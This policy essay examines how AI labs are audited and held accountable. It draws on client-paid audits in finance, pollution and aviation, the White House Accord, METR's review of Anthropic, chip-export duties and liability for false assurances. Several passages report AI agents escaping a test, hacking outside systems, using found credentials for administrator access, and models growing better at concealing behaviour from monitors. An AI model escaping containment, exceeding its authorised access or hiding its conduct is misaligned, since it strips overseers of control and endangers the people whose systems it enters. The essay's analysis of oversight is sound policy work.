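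Critics fear that the White House could soften the centre's findings to please technology companies. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and it has no permanent leader. One director lost the job within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months.

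The centre was never fully independent, since the commerce secretary also works for the president. More seriously, it has stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and Congress began asking why in August. When a testing body publishes its methods and results, outsiders have some chance of noticing that someone has changed a finding. Without publication, they have to trust the centre and everyone it reports to.

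Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power. From 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission had to both encourage the nuclear industry and regulate its safety. Critics argued that an agency that wanted more reactors would be reluctant to find fault with them. In 1974, Congress abolished the commission and gave licensing and safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and development to a separate agency that was later absorbed into the Department of Energy.

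The split removed one conflict, but many of the same people went on regulating the same companies and relying on them for much of their information. It may also have created the opposite bias. A safety regulator is blamed for accidents but gets no credit for cheap electricity, so it has reason to be too cautious. Congress partly accepted this criticism in 2024, when it told the commission to avoid unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear power.

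The American AI testing centre has both "innovation" and "standards" in its name, and the White House wants American companies to lead the world in AI. The European AI Office likewise both enforces the AI Act and helps European companies develop AI. Splitting either body would make hiring harder, because few people understand the newest models and the two resulting agencies would compete for them. Since the American centre doesn't license anything, Congress could protect most of its usefulness without splitting it, by requiring it to publish its results and giving its director a fixed term.

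## Who chooses and pays the safety auditor

The federal testing centre is small and licenses nothing, so most outside inspection of American AI companies will probably be private. In September 2026, Nvidia and five other companies promised the White House that each would hire an "independent external auditor". Each company will choose and pay its own auditor, an arrangement known as a client-paid audit. Accountants, credit raters, pollution inspectors and aircraft engineers have all worked this way, and their experience shows how such audits go wrong and which remedies help.

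### How a client-paid audit drifts

Suppose a lab wants an outside opinion on the system that confines its AI agents. Five honest firms offer to do the job, but some look harder than others, and they would report 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 serious faults in the same system. The lab knows their reputations and hires the firm that will find 2. A firm chosen at random would have found 6 on average. The public gets a misleading report even though nobody has lied or taken a bribe.

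The lab also decides what the auditor examines. It might have the auditor test whether an agent can escape over the internet, but not whether a careless employee could let it out. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers can mistake such a narrow finding for a broader endorsement.

An auditor that reports a serious problem may lose future business. If the lab pays $5 million a year and the auditor hopes to keep it as a client for ten more years, a finding that makes the lab 20 percentage points more likely to leave costs the auditor about $10 million in expected fees. The auditor could avoid that loss by softening the wording, and would lose nothing by doing so unless someone found out.

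Reputation is a weak check on auditors, as it is on forecasters, when mistakes take years to show, and investigators may never connect a fault in an AI model with the audit. This weakens the usual defence, which is that auditors depend on their reputations because nobody would pay for the signature of a firm that passes everything. There are also very few leading labs, so losing one client would hurt an evaluator with six clients much more than a large accounting firm with a thousand.

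### Bond ratings after 1974

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for the grades. Moody's began charging the borrowers in 1970 and Standard and Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974, so for four years borrowers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P to rate the same bonds.

In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (2012), Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared S&P's and Moody's ratings before and after S&P switched from charging investors to charging borrowers in 1974. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before the switch and rose to match them afterwards. The increase was confined to bonds that created a greater conflict of interest, either because they were likely to bring in larger fees or because their credit quality was lower. This pattern is hard to explain if S&P had simply decided that its old methods were too harsh.

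The comparison can't establish which ratings were more accurate. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) comes closer by comparing ratings with defaults. Firms that had been with a rating agency for longer had better ratings than otherwise similar firms, but didn't default any less often. Investors partly corrected for this by paying less for those firms' bonds. They could do so because bond markets constantly produce prices and defaults, whereas someone reading an AI safety audit has no similar data to check it against.

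Having someone other than the supplier pay the auditor doesn't necessarily remove the conflict of interest. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, a rating agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds that offered a higher yield. Regulations make low-rated bonds expensive for some investors to hold, so those investors like generous ratings on high-yield bonds. Similarly, a bank that had already built its business around an AI model might prefer an auditor who let it keep using the model.

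PPI, an American think tank, defends the system in which borrowers pay for their own credit ratings. It points out that even among the mortgage-backed securities at the centre of the 2008 crisis, the better-rated ones defaulted less often. But the ranking can be right even when every grade is too generous. If 10% of top-grade bonds default and 20% of second-grade bonds do, the ranking is correct, but an investor who expected 1% of the top grade to default still loses a lot of money. For AI, how safe a lab is matters more than how it ranks, since the safest lab might not be safe enough.

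In 2010, the US Senate voted for a board that would assign credit rating agencies to certain bonds, so that borrowers could no longer choose them. The final law only told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study the idea, and the SEC never adopted it. An Indian state has tried a very similar system for pollution audits.

### The Gujarat trial

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant used to hire its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative in a two-year experiment with the regulator. The experiment is the strongest evidence available on client-paid audits because the team randomly assigned plants to the new system, so any difference between the groups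 should come from the system rather than the kind of plant.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The team left 240 of them alone and changed several things at once for the other 233:

- The team assigned auditors at random, so a plant couldn't pick a lenient one.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, so a plant couldn't withhold it.
- Other technicians went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements, so an auditor who invented a number might get caught.
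- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The team also took its own measurements at plants in the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the team found that 59% did. The false readings tended to fall just below the limit, as would be expected if auditors had invented them.

Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard. Some audit firms worked under both the old and new systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. The reform therefore worked at least partly by changing how firms behaved, not only by replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

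The plants' emissions then fell by about 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the plants' readings vary), and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. Gujarat's regulator can close a plant or cut off its electricity, but it tends to save such penalties for the worst offenders. Accurate reports made those penalties a real threat. Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state in 2015.

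The team introduced the changes together, so the trial doesn't show how much each one contributed. A government that copied only the random assignment, without the re-checks, might get a much smaller improvement.

As with lead in petrol, the bigger difficulty in applying the result to AI is that a technician can measure pollution but not the chance that a model would resist human control. Some parts of an AI audit can be re-checked like a chimney reading, though. If an auditor reports that an agent escaped from its container in 3 of 200 trials, a second team can run the trials again. For the rest of the audit, a re-check would only compare one expert's judgment with another's.

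The Gujarat auditors also reported to a regulator that could act on their findings. If the same honest reports had gone only to the plants' own directors, they would have had much less reason to clean up.

### What the law changed after Enron

Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts in financial statements that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved. In 2000, Enron had paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen could have lost both the audit and the other work if it had upset Enron's managers.

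The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forbids auditors to sell the companies they audit many other services, such as bookkeeping, valuations and the design of financial computer systems. This reduces the income an auditor could lose if it lost the client, and stops it from checking its own work. The partner in charge of an audit must step aside after five years. A committee of the client's independent directors now hires the auditor and sets the fee, which managers often did before.

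The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors. The board re-examines a selection of audits each year. Most of its money comes from a levy on listed companies, so no audit firm can cut its budget.

The client still pays for its own audit under this system, and auditors still make a lot of mistakes, which are known only because the board examines their work. In 39% of the audits it examined in 2024, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, down from 46% a year earlier. The board deliberately picks risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

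The inspections mattered enough to KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, that some of its senior staff obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect and improved those files beforehand. In 2019, KPMG paid a $50 million penalty over this and over cheating in its internal training exams. Inspectors can learn how auditors normally work only if the auditors don't know in advance which audits will be checked.

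Auditors are still tempted to sell their clients extra services. Hodge (2026) reports in *UK regulator warns audit firms over independence risks of hyping AI insights* that Britain's audit regulator warned firms in November 2026 not to exaggerate their use of AI to sell clients additional services. An AI evaluator could easily face the same temptation. If it finds a gap in a lab's monitoring, it may also know how to fix it, and if it sold the lab that fix, it would be auditing its own work the following year.

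### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

In aviation, the manufacturer goes further and employs some of the inspectors itself. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets some Boeing employees do certification work on its behalf. Boeing pays and manages them. The main argument for the arrangement is that they know the aircraft.

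Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, new software called MCAS had pushed the nose down repeatedly after a faulty sensor reading. In September 2020, a committee of the House of Representatives reported that the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA had a conflict of interest built into their jobs. Several of them knew about a simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS fault and judged the outcome catastrophic, but they never told the FAA.

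The House committee also obtained Boeing's 2016 survey of these employees, whose job was to tell the regulator about problems. In it, 39% reported undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it.

However, an expert committee appointed by the transport secretary concluded in January 2020 that delegation was effective and that the FAA should keep it. The House committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own engineers and sided with Boeing, so replacing Boeing's employees with public officials might not have been enough.

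Congress kept the system but changed its rules in a law passed in December 2020. The FAA now approves each Boeing employee who acts for it as an inspector and provides FAA advisers for them to consult. Supervisors who interfere with the inspectors' work can face penalties. An expert panel that reviewed Boeing in 2024 found that these changes had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but hadn't removed them, because managers could still influence the inspectors' pay and their chances of being laid off.

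In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft. When it gave some of that work back in September 2025, Boeing and the FAA began issuing the certificates in alternate weeks, so the FAA can compare Boeing's weeks with its own. A government tester could alternate with an AI lab in the same way, by evaluating every second model itself.

### The White House Accord

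Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest cloud operators, did not. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document with four layers of control. The accord gave no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed some dates with the government's AI task force in December.

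| Layer | What each company has agreed to set up | First deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal controls | Monitoring of models' abilities and behaviour, in training and in deployment | Roadmap by 31 December 2026, minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Staff who check that the controls work and that the company fixes faults | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | An outsider who assesses the controls | Hire by 31 December 2026, no date for finishing |
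| Board committee | Independent directors who receive reports from the teams and auditors | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Oddly, each company is due to hire its auditor a month before it has to have minimum standards for the auditor to check.

The structure closely resembles the one that American law requires for company accounts, with managers, internal checkers, an outside auditor and a committee of directors. Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, knows that system well from his time leading the SEC, which oversees the PCAOB. But the Accord has no equivalent of the PCAOB. It also doesn't ban the auditor from selling other services to its client or limit how long the two can work together.

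According to Desai, the Accord's main gaps are that it doesn't specify who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. A lab could hire a firm that had helped design its controls, or one partly owned by the lab's investors, and still have what the Accord calls an independent auditor.

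Nvidia's position is especially awkward. The signers have agreed to meet regularly to set AI safety standards, so Nvidia will help write standards that its own security products might satisfy, alongside labs in which it owns shares. The Accord applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models, so an audit of Nvidia would presumably cover its models. The auditor would not be responsible for checking whether Huang's public assurances are true.

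### Who criticises the Accord, and who defends it

In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Tom Wheeler (2026), a former head of the US Federal Communications Commission, argues that AI companies remain free to decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. He was writing for the Brookings Institution, a think tank that takes money from the companies he criticises. A note on his earlier article, *The empty national AI policy framework*, names Google, Amazon and Meta as unrestricted donors. His criticism goes against Brookings' financial interest, which makes it a little more credible.

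Audit firms have the opposite interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, according to a note above her article. She recommends minimum qualifications for assessors and says accreditation can help show competence. Such rules would probably bring Schellman customers and make it harder for cheaper firms to compete. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary from another audit firm, A-LIGN, is open about this interest, arguing that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut as well as protect the public.

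Still, anyone can check the firms' main point by searching two pages for a definition of independence. Their financial interest matters more when they propose a remedy. Both firms would keep having clients pay their auditors, and a firm that depends on those fees is unlikely to recommend that a public body assign auditors by lot.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* found no mechanism to make the companies keep their promises. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) adds that the companies were already doing some of what they agreed to, or had already promised to do it.

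There is nevertheless a reasonable case for starting this way. Congress has been unable to agree on a law, and the companies are due to hire auditors only three months after signing. Nobody yet knows what a good AI audit looks like, so a detailed law might force everyone to use a poor method for years. The Accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that "this is a start". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the framework a positive step in many ways, though it leaves other questions unanswered.

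Another reason Trump gave was that models are too complex for outsiders to examine. If he is right, the Accord's external auditors would seem to serve little purpose. But outsiders have found serious weaknesses in labs' safety work when the labs let them in.

The argument from experience is the strongest one for a voluntary start, but it holds only if people can see the results. If the companies keep the six audits private, Congress will know no more about good auditing in 2028 than it does now. Early habits may also stick, because once labs have comfortable relationships with their auditors, both sides will have a reason to resist stricter rules. The companies could deal with much of this without a law by publishing each auditor's name, fee, scope and main findings.

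### The evaluators that labs already use

METR is a charity funded mainly by donations. It has said it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although labs have given it computing credits and free access to their models. Irregular, which helped RAND with its security recommendations, charges labs and governments for testing. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the government and funded by taxpayers.

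These evaluators depend on the labs to different degrees. Labs pay Irregular and could stop, but they don't pay METR. Donors can have ties to labs, as SaferAI's main funder does. All three evaluators need the labs' cooperation to see unreleased models and internal records. METR's founder used to work at OpenAI, and people in this small field often move between evaluators and labs, so an evaluator's staff may be judging friends or a future employer.

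METR has shown that an evaluator in this position can publish an unwelcome finding. In October 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing unintended goals was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do that much harm. It gave much less credit to the company's safeguards. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

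Anthropic invited criticism as its share sale approached, when criticism could be especially costly. The review also separated a reassuring conclusion from the weak evidence behind it, which a simple pass or fail could not have done. An investor who read only the conclusion would expect the risk to stay low and would miss the reasons to think it would rise as the models improved.

But this is only one case, and Anthropic agreed to the review. Labs that expect a bad review can decline one, and the public then sees nothing. METR also saw examples that lowered its opinion of Anthropic's monitoring, but the public version leaves them out, so readers can't check them. If Anthropic disliked the result, it could end METR's access next year, and no law would require it to let anyone else in.

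### What European and state law require

Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasts the Accord with European law, though the difference is smaller than the headline suggests. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but it doesn't require an outside evaluator. Developers who sign a voluntary code of practice, which Meta refused to do, agree to use independent external evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they have searched and can't find anyone qualified.

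The EU's main advantage is that its AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and the developer must give them access. The Office has been able to enforce this since August 2026. A developer that hires a lenient evaluator therefore runs some risk that a stricter one will later evaluate the same model.

Another European law, the Digital Services Act, already defines independence for technology auditors. It requires the largest online platforms, including some run by Google and Meta, to pay for an outside audit every year. The auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the audit in the previous 12 months, can't audit it for more than ten years in a row and can't accept a fee that depends on the result. Google and Meta, which both signed the Accord, are already subject to these rules, so it would be hard for them to argue that similar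 ones are unworkable.

California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, report how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer can comply by saying it used none. An earlier California bill would have required annual independent audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, largely follows California's approach.

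### A stricter design

The Gujarat system could be adapted for AI labs. A public body would keep a list of qualified evaluators and assign one to each lab at random, with the fees paid from a levy on the labs. The evaluator would send its full report to the public body and publish a summary, and a second team would repeat a random sample of the tests. If each audit cost $5 million, six a year would cost $30 million, which is a little over half an hour of Nvidia's revenue.

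The shortage of independent experts is therefore a bigger obstacle than money. Each new evaluator would also need access to some of the industry's most valuable secrets, which a thief or a foreign government might try to obtain through the evaluator. A small pool of vetted evaluators on three-year terms would reduce this risk. If a lab couldn't end a term early, it also couldn't use dismissal to punish an evaluator for an unwelcome report.

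The table compares this design with the arrangements that already exist.

| Arrangement | Who selects the inspector | Who pays | Who sees the report | Who re-checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bond ratings since the 1970s | The borrower | The borrower | Usually the public | The SEC examines the agencies, but nobody repeats the rating |
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The regulator | Hardly anyone |
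| Gujarat, trial | The researchers, by lot | A central fund | The regulator | Other technicians, on a random sample |
| US company accounts | Independent directors | The company | The public sees the opinion, and the directors see more | The PCAOB, on a selection of audits |
| Boeing since 2020 | Boeing, with the FAA's approval | Boeing | The FAA | The FAA |
| METR's review of Anthropic | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | Mainly METR's donors | The public, without some examples | Nobody |
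| The Accord | The company | Presumably the company | The board committee, with no duty to publish | Nobody named |
| EU code of practice | The developer | The developer | The AI Office | The AI Office, if it chooses |
| Stricter design for labs | A public body, by lot | A levy on labs | The public body in full, the public in summary | A second team, on a random sample |

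## Legal duties on suppliers and penalties for false assurances

If an auditor found that a lab couldn't contain its AI agents, nothing in the Accord would stop Nvidia from selling that lab more chips. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, says he would voluntarily stop selling to such a lab, and that governments already have the laws they need. "I'm saying that we have lots of laws and regulations. Apply it," he told Ezra Klein in September, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems*.

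The law can require a supplier to check its customers, which turns a promise to refuse dangerous ones into a legal duty. It can also punish a company for making false statements.

### Huang's promise to refuse unsafe customers

Huang made his promise in a Bloomberg interview in October 2026, but qualified it by saying that Nvidia would talk to the developer first and that its chips are general-purpose. According to The Straits Times, he also said in the interview that AI can be controlled and that people worry about it too much, so he probably doesn't expect to have to keep the promise.

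He also called the situation hypothetical, although by then OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models had also broken into real computer systems. If neither lab counted as an unsafe developer, it is unclear which developer would. Nvidia would also be judging companies in which it owns shares, and it has agreed to guarantee OpenAI's rent.

Nvidia does turn customers away for other reasons. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he would cut off customers*, reports that in 2025 Nvidia drew up a list of approved buyers in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, and that more than half of its earlier customers there can no longer buy. The list was presumably meant to prevent smuggling, so Nvidia can vet buyers strictly when it has a legal reason to.

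If only Nvidia refused to supply a lab, the refusal might not achieve much. Labs rent much of their compute from cloud operators, so Nvidia would also have to persuade companies such as Microsoft and CoreWeave to stop serving the lab. Chips already in data centres would keep working, and the lab could switch to AMD chips or rent ones designed by Google or Amazon. Switching would take time during a shortage, so the refusal would probably slow the lab's growth without ending the experiment that had worried Nvidia.

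If Nvidia and AMD agreed to refuse the same lab, the lab might sue them for an illegal boycott. TechSpot notes that several labs already face an antitrust lawsuit over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. A law that bound every supplier would largely solve this problem, because the suppliers wouldn't need an agreement. It would also make it illegal for a competitor to fill an order that another supplier had refused.

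### The duty on opioid distributors

American drug distributors deliver medicines to pharmacies and, like Nvidia, earn more when they ship more. Since 1971, federal rules have required them to look for suspicious orders of addictive drugs and report them to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). An order is suspicious if it is unusually large, unusually frequent or very different from the customer's normal pattern. The DEA also told distributors not to ship a suspicious order unless they had investigated it and resolved their doubts, and a federal appeals court upheld that requirement in 2017.

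If a pharmacy that usually orders 5,000 opioid pills a month suddenly orders 40,000, the distributor has to hold the order and ask why. A new cancer clinic next door might explain the increase. If the pharmacy has no good explanation, the distributor must refuse the order, even though that means losing the sale.

Distributors often shipped the pills anyway. In two years, they sent nearly nine million hydrocodone pills to one pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of about 400 people. According to the Justice Department, McKesson, one of the largest distributors, processed more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs in Colorado between 2008 and 2013 and reported 16 of them as suspicious.

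The distributors replied that they had supplied licensed pharmacies, which were filling doctors' prescriptions. They also pointed out that the DEA itself set limits on opioid production and received records of shipments, while a distributor couldn't see what its rivals were sending to the same pharmacy. Their defence resembles Huang's testimony that the end users of smuggled chips are "not my customers". A federal judge ruled for the three largest distributors in a West Virginia case in 2022, but an appeals court revived the case in 2025.

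McKesson paid $13.25 million in 2008 over its failure to report suspicious orders and promised to do better. It paid another $150 million in 2017 over similar failures, when its annual revenue was nearly $200 billion. Distributors had meanwhile supported a 2016 law that made it harder for the DEA to freeze dangerous shipments.

The settlements became large only after opioids had killed about half a million Americans. In 2022, the three largest distributors agreed to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years, without admitting wrongdoing. They also agreed to set up a clearinghouse that combines their shipping data, so a pharmacy can't hide a huge order by splitting it among them.

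A lab could split its orders in the same way, so AI suppliers might need a similar clearinghouse. But the test for a suspicious order would not work well for chips, because nearly every order from a leading lab is unusually large, and an order's size does not show whether the lab can contain its agents. A supplier would need evidence from inside the lab, such as an auditor's report.

### What export licensing requires of chip sellers

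Suppliers need a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to sell advanced chips to China, so they already have a legal duty to check some customers. The official who decides on the licence doesn't earn anything from the sale, although the government does collect a fee on some sales to China.

The rules became more detailed during 2026. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials review applications to sell certain chips to China. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the exporter must confirm that no banned user will get access to the chips, even remotely, and the Chinese buyer must vet its own customers. Part of the checking therefore falls to a company that profits from renting out the chips. In May, BIS confirmed that the licence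 requirements cover Chinese-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries in any country (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

The newest rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires a seller to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS (2026) describes the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around the limits on chip shipments by renting the same computing power in a third country.

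Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100, its leading chip in 2023, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. The licence duty also applies to an operator that starts renting the chips to a Chinese company after the sale, even if it had no part in the original deal. Data centres that were already providing significant compute to such companies must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue.

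The rule also requires a licence for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the government fears diversion, but exempts qualifying American-owned buyers.

The word "knows" has a broader meaning in export law than in ordinary speech. It includes awareness that something is highly probable, and a court or official can infer that awareness if a seller deliberately avoided finding out. In theory, then, a supplier can't protect itself by asking its customers few questions, though deliberate avoidance is hard to prove.

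In August 2020, the US government restricted sales to Huawei, a Chinese technology company. The hard-drive maker Seagate ignored the rule and sold Huawei about $1.1 billion worth of drives, while its two main competitors stopped supplying the company. In 2023, Seagate agreed to pay $300 million, which the US Bureau of Industry and Security estimated was more than twice its profit on those sales. A penalty of that size makes breaking the rule unprofitable if the company expects to be caught.

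None of these rules concerns whether a customer develops AI safely. An American lab with poor containment can buy as many chips as it can afford, while a careful Chinese developer may get none. But the rules weaken Huang's point that chips are general-purpose, because the government restricts general-purpose chips based on who will use them, and it could also consider how safely those users develop AI.

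Under such a law, a public body would test whether labs could contain their agents. If a lab failed, every supplier and cloud operator would have to stop adding to its compute until it passed. Suppliers wouldn't have to judge for themselves whether a lab could contain its agents. However, foreign chip designers beyond the reach of American law could still sell to a lab that failed, and a mistaken finding could cost the lab billions.

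The government might also abuse the power to decide whether a lab can buy chips. Nolan reports that the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow unrestricted lawful use of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance. A district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated illegally, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. A lab would want a quick right of appeal before it trusted officials with this power.

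### When a false statement to investors is unlawful

American securities law punishes some false statements, but it mainly protects people who trade shares. Investors who sue over something an executive said generally have to prove that it was false or misleading about a fact important to investors, that the speaker knew this or was reckless, and that they lost money as a result. Even a statement made in an interview, outside any official filing, can count if it affects the share price.

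Suppose an Nvidia executive said that the company's safety platform had stopped every attack in testing, when its records showed 30 escapes in 200 trials. That would be a false statement of fact. If the shares fell when the records came out, investors could have a strong case.

Opinions have much more legal protection than statements of fact. Omnicare, a company that supplied drugs to nursing homes, told investors it believed its contracts with drug makers were legal. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks, and investors sued. In 2015, the Supreme Court ruled that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can still mislead investors if the speaker leaves out important facts about the basis for it. For example, investors could have had a valid claim if Omnicare had said it believed the contracts were legal without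 disclosing that its own lawyers had told it the opposite.

Huang's claim that there is a 0% chance of the world ending in 2030 is an opinion about the future. He would have broken the law only if he didn't believe it, or if he had left out something investors would expect it to take into account, such as an internal Nvidia study that found a substantial risk. Nobody has produced evidence of either. A listener probably wouldn't assume he had commissioned a study, so a loose remark in an interview is legally safer than a careful-sounding estimate.

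Congress gave forecasts further protection in 1995. In a private lawsuit, a listed company is generally not liable for a forecast if the forecast comes with meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if investors can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. This is one reason annual reports contain so many warnings.

### Nvidia's penalty over cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has paid a penalty for telling investors too little about where its sales came from. In 2017, people bought many of its gaming chips to mine cryptocurrency, which means earning digital coins by verifying transactions with computers. The SEC (2022) found that Nvidia had information showing that mining was driving much of the growth in its gaming sales, but left this out of two quarterly reports. Investors needed to know because demand from miners could disappear if cryptocurrency prices fell.

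The omission was worse because Nvidia told investors that cryptocurrency was increasing demand in other parts of its business, which implied that cryptocurrency wasn't important in gaming. Nvidia agreed to pay $5.5 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC relied on provisions that can be broken through carelessness, so it didn't have to prove intent to deceive.

The $5.5 million penalty equals about six minutes of sales at Nvidia's current revenue. Private lawsuits can cost more. Shareholders separately accused Nvidia and Huang of playing down how much the company depended on cryptocurrency miners. They pointed out that its share price fell by more than a quarter over two days in November 2018. The Supreme Court dismissed Nvidia's appeal in December 2024, which allowed the case to continue.

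The penalty matters for AI because Nvidia's investments and guarantees now help its customers pay for chips. If Nvidia hid how much of its growth depended on this support, it could be repeating the offence. So far, it has disclosed a great deal about the support. But the rule concerns the source of Nvidia's revenue, so an executive could comply with it and still mislead the public about AI's dangers.

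### What Anthropic had to tell investors

A company selling shares to the public for the first time faces stricter rules. Its prospectus must describe the main risks of the investment, and the company can be liable for a misleading statement in it even if the mistake was honest. The 1995 protection for forecasts doesn't apply to a first share sale.

Anthropic's prospectus describes specific incidents as well as giving general warnings. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the prospectus discloses four models that gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened somebody's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried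 to evade oversight.

Companies have good legal reason to report such events plainly. In 2021, a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent, Alphabet, for warning that security problems could happen when it had already discovered one. Anthropic could have faced the same complaint if it had warned only that its models might one day break into other systems.

According to Nolan, Anthropic also warns that it may become less able to measure whether its models are pursuing the intended goals, because the models are getting better at concealing their behaviour. It adds that the whole insurance industry might not have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI accident. That would affect more than shareholders, because victims might be unable to collect the damages they are owed.

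Two critics still find the prospectus inadequate. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that it has little about the risks to people other than investors, and proposes a second prospectus for the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks it plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. A prospectus can comply with securities law and still be open to both complaints, because the law is concerned with what could reduce the value of the shares, and this prospectus accordingly presents even human extinction as a risk to an investment.

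### The tobacco judgment

In August 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the largest American cigarette companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about smoking. The government had sued under a racketeering law, designed for organised crime, that covers repeated schemes to obtain money by fraud. The case shows that courts can punish false reassurance even when the victims are customers instead of shareholders.

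The tobacco companies had said publicly that nobody had proved smoking caused disease, and they argued that the Constitution protected such statements as part of a scientific debate. But their internal documents showed that they knew about the harm, and the courts held that the Constitution does not protect deliberate fraud.

A similar case against an AI supplier would be difficult to bring. Optimistic claims aren't fraud if the executives making them are sincere, so the government would have to prove that they didn't believe what they said. Huang's critics haven't produced anything like the tobacco documents. But investigators obtained those through years of lawsuits, so the lack of similar documents is only weak evidence that a company has nothing to hide.

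Even after winning, the government couldn't take the tobacco companies' past profits. It had sought $280 billion, but an appeals court ruled that this part of the racketeering law allowed only measures to prevent future violations. Kessler ordered the companies to publish corrections, and they fought over the wording until 2017. Many of the people they had misled had died by the time the first corrections appeared in newspapers and on television that year.

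### The Federal Trade Commission and product claims

Consumer-protection law is easier to apply because it doesn't require proof of intent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. It also expects a company to have a reasonable basis before making a factual claim about its product.

In 2024, the FTC accused Evolv, which sells AI-powered security scanners, of exaggerating how well they detected weapons in schools. A student had carried a seven-inch knife through one scanner undetected and then stabbed another student. Evolv agreed to stop making unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts, but paid no fine. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, although it can seek large penalties if the company later breaks the resulting order.

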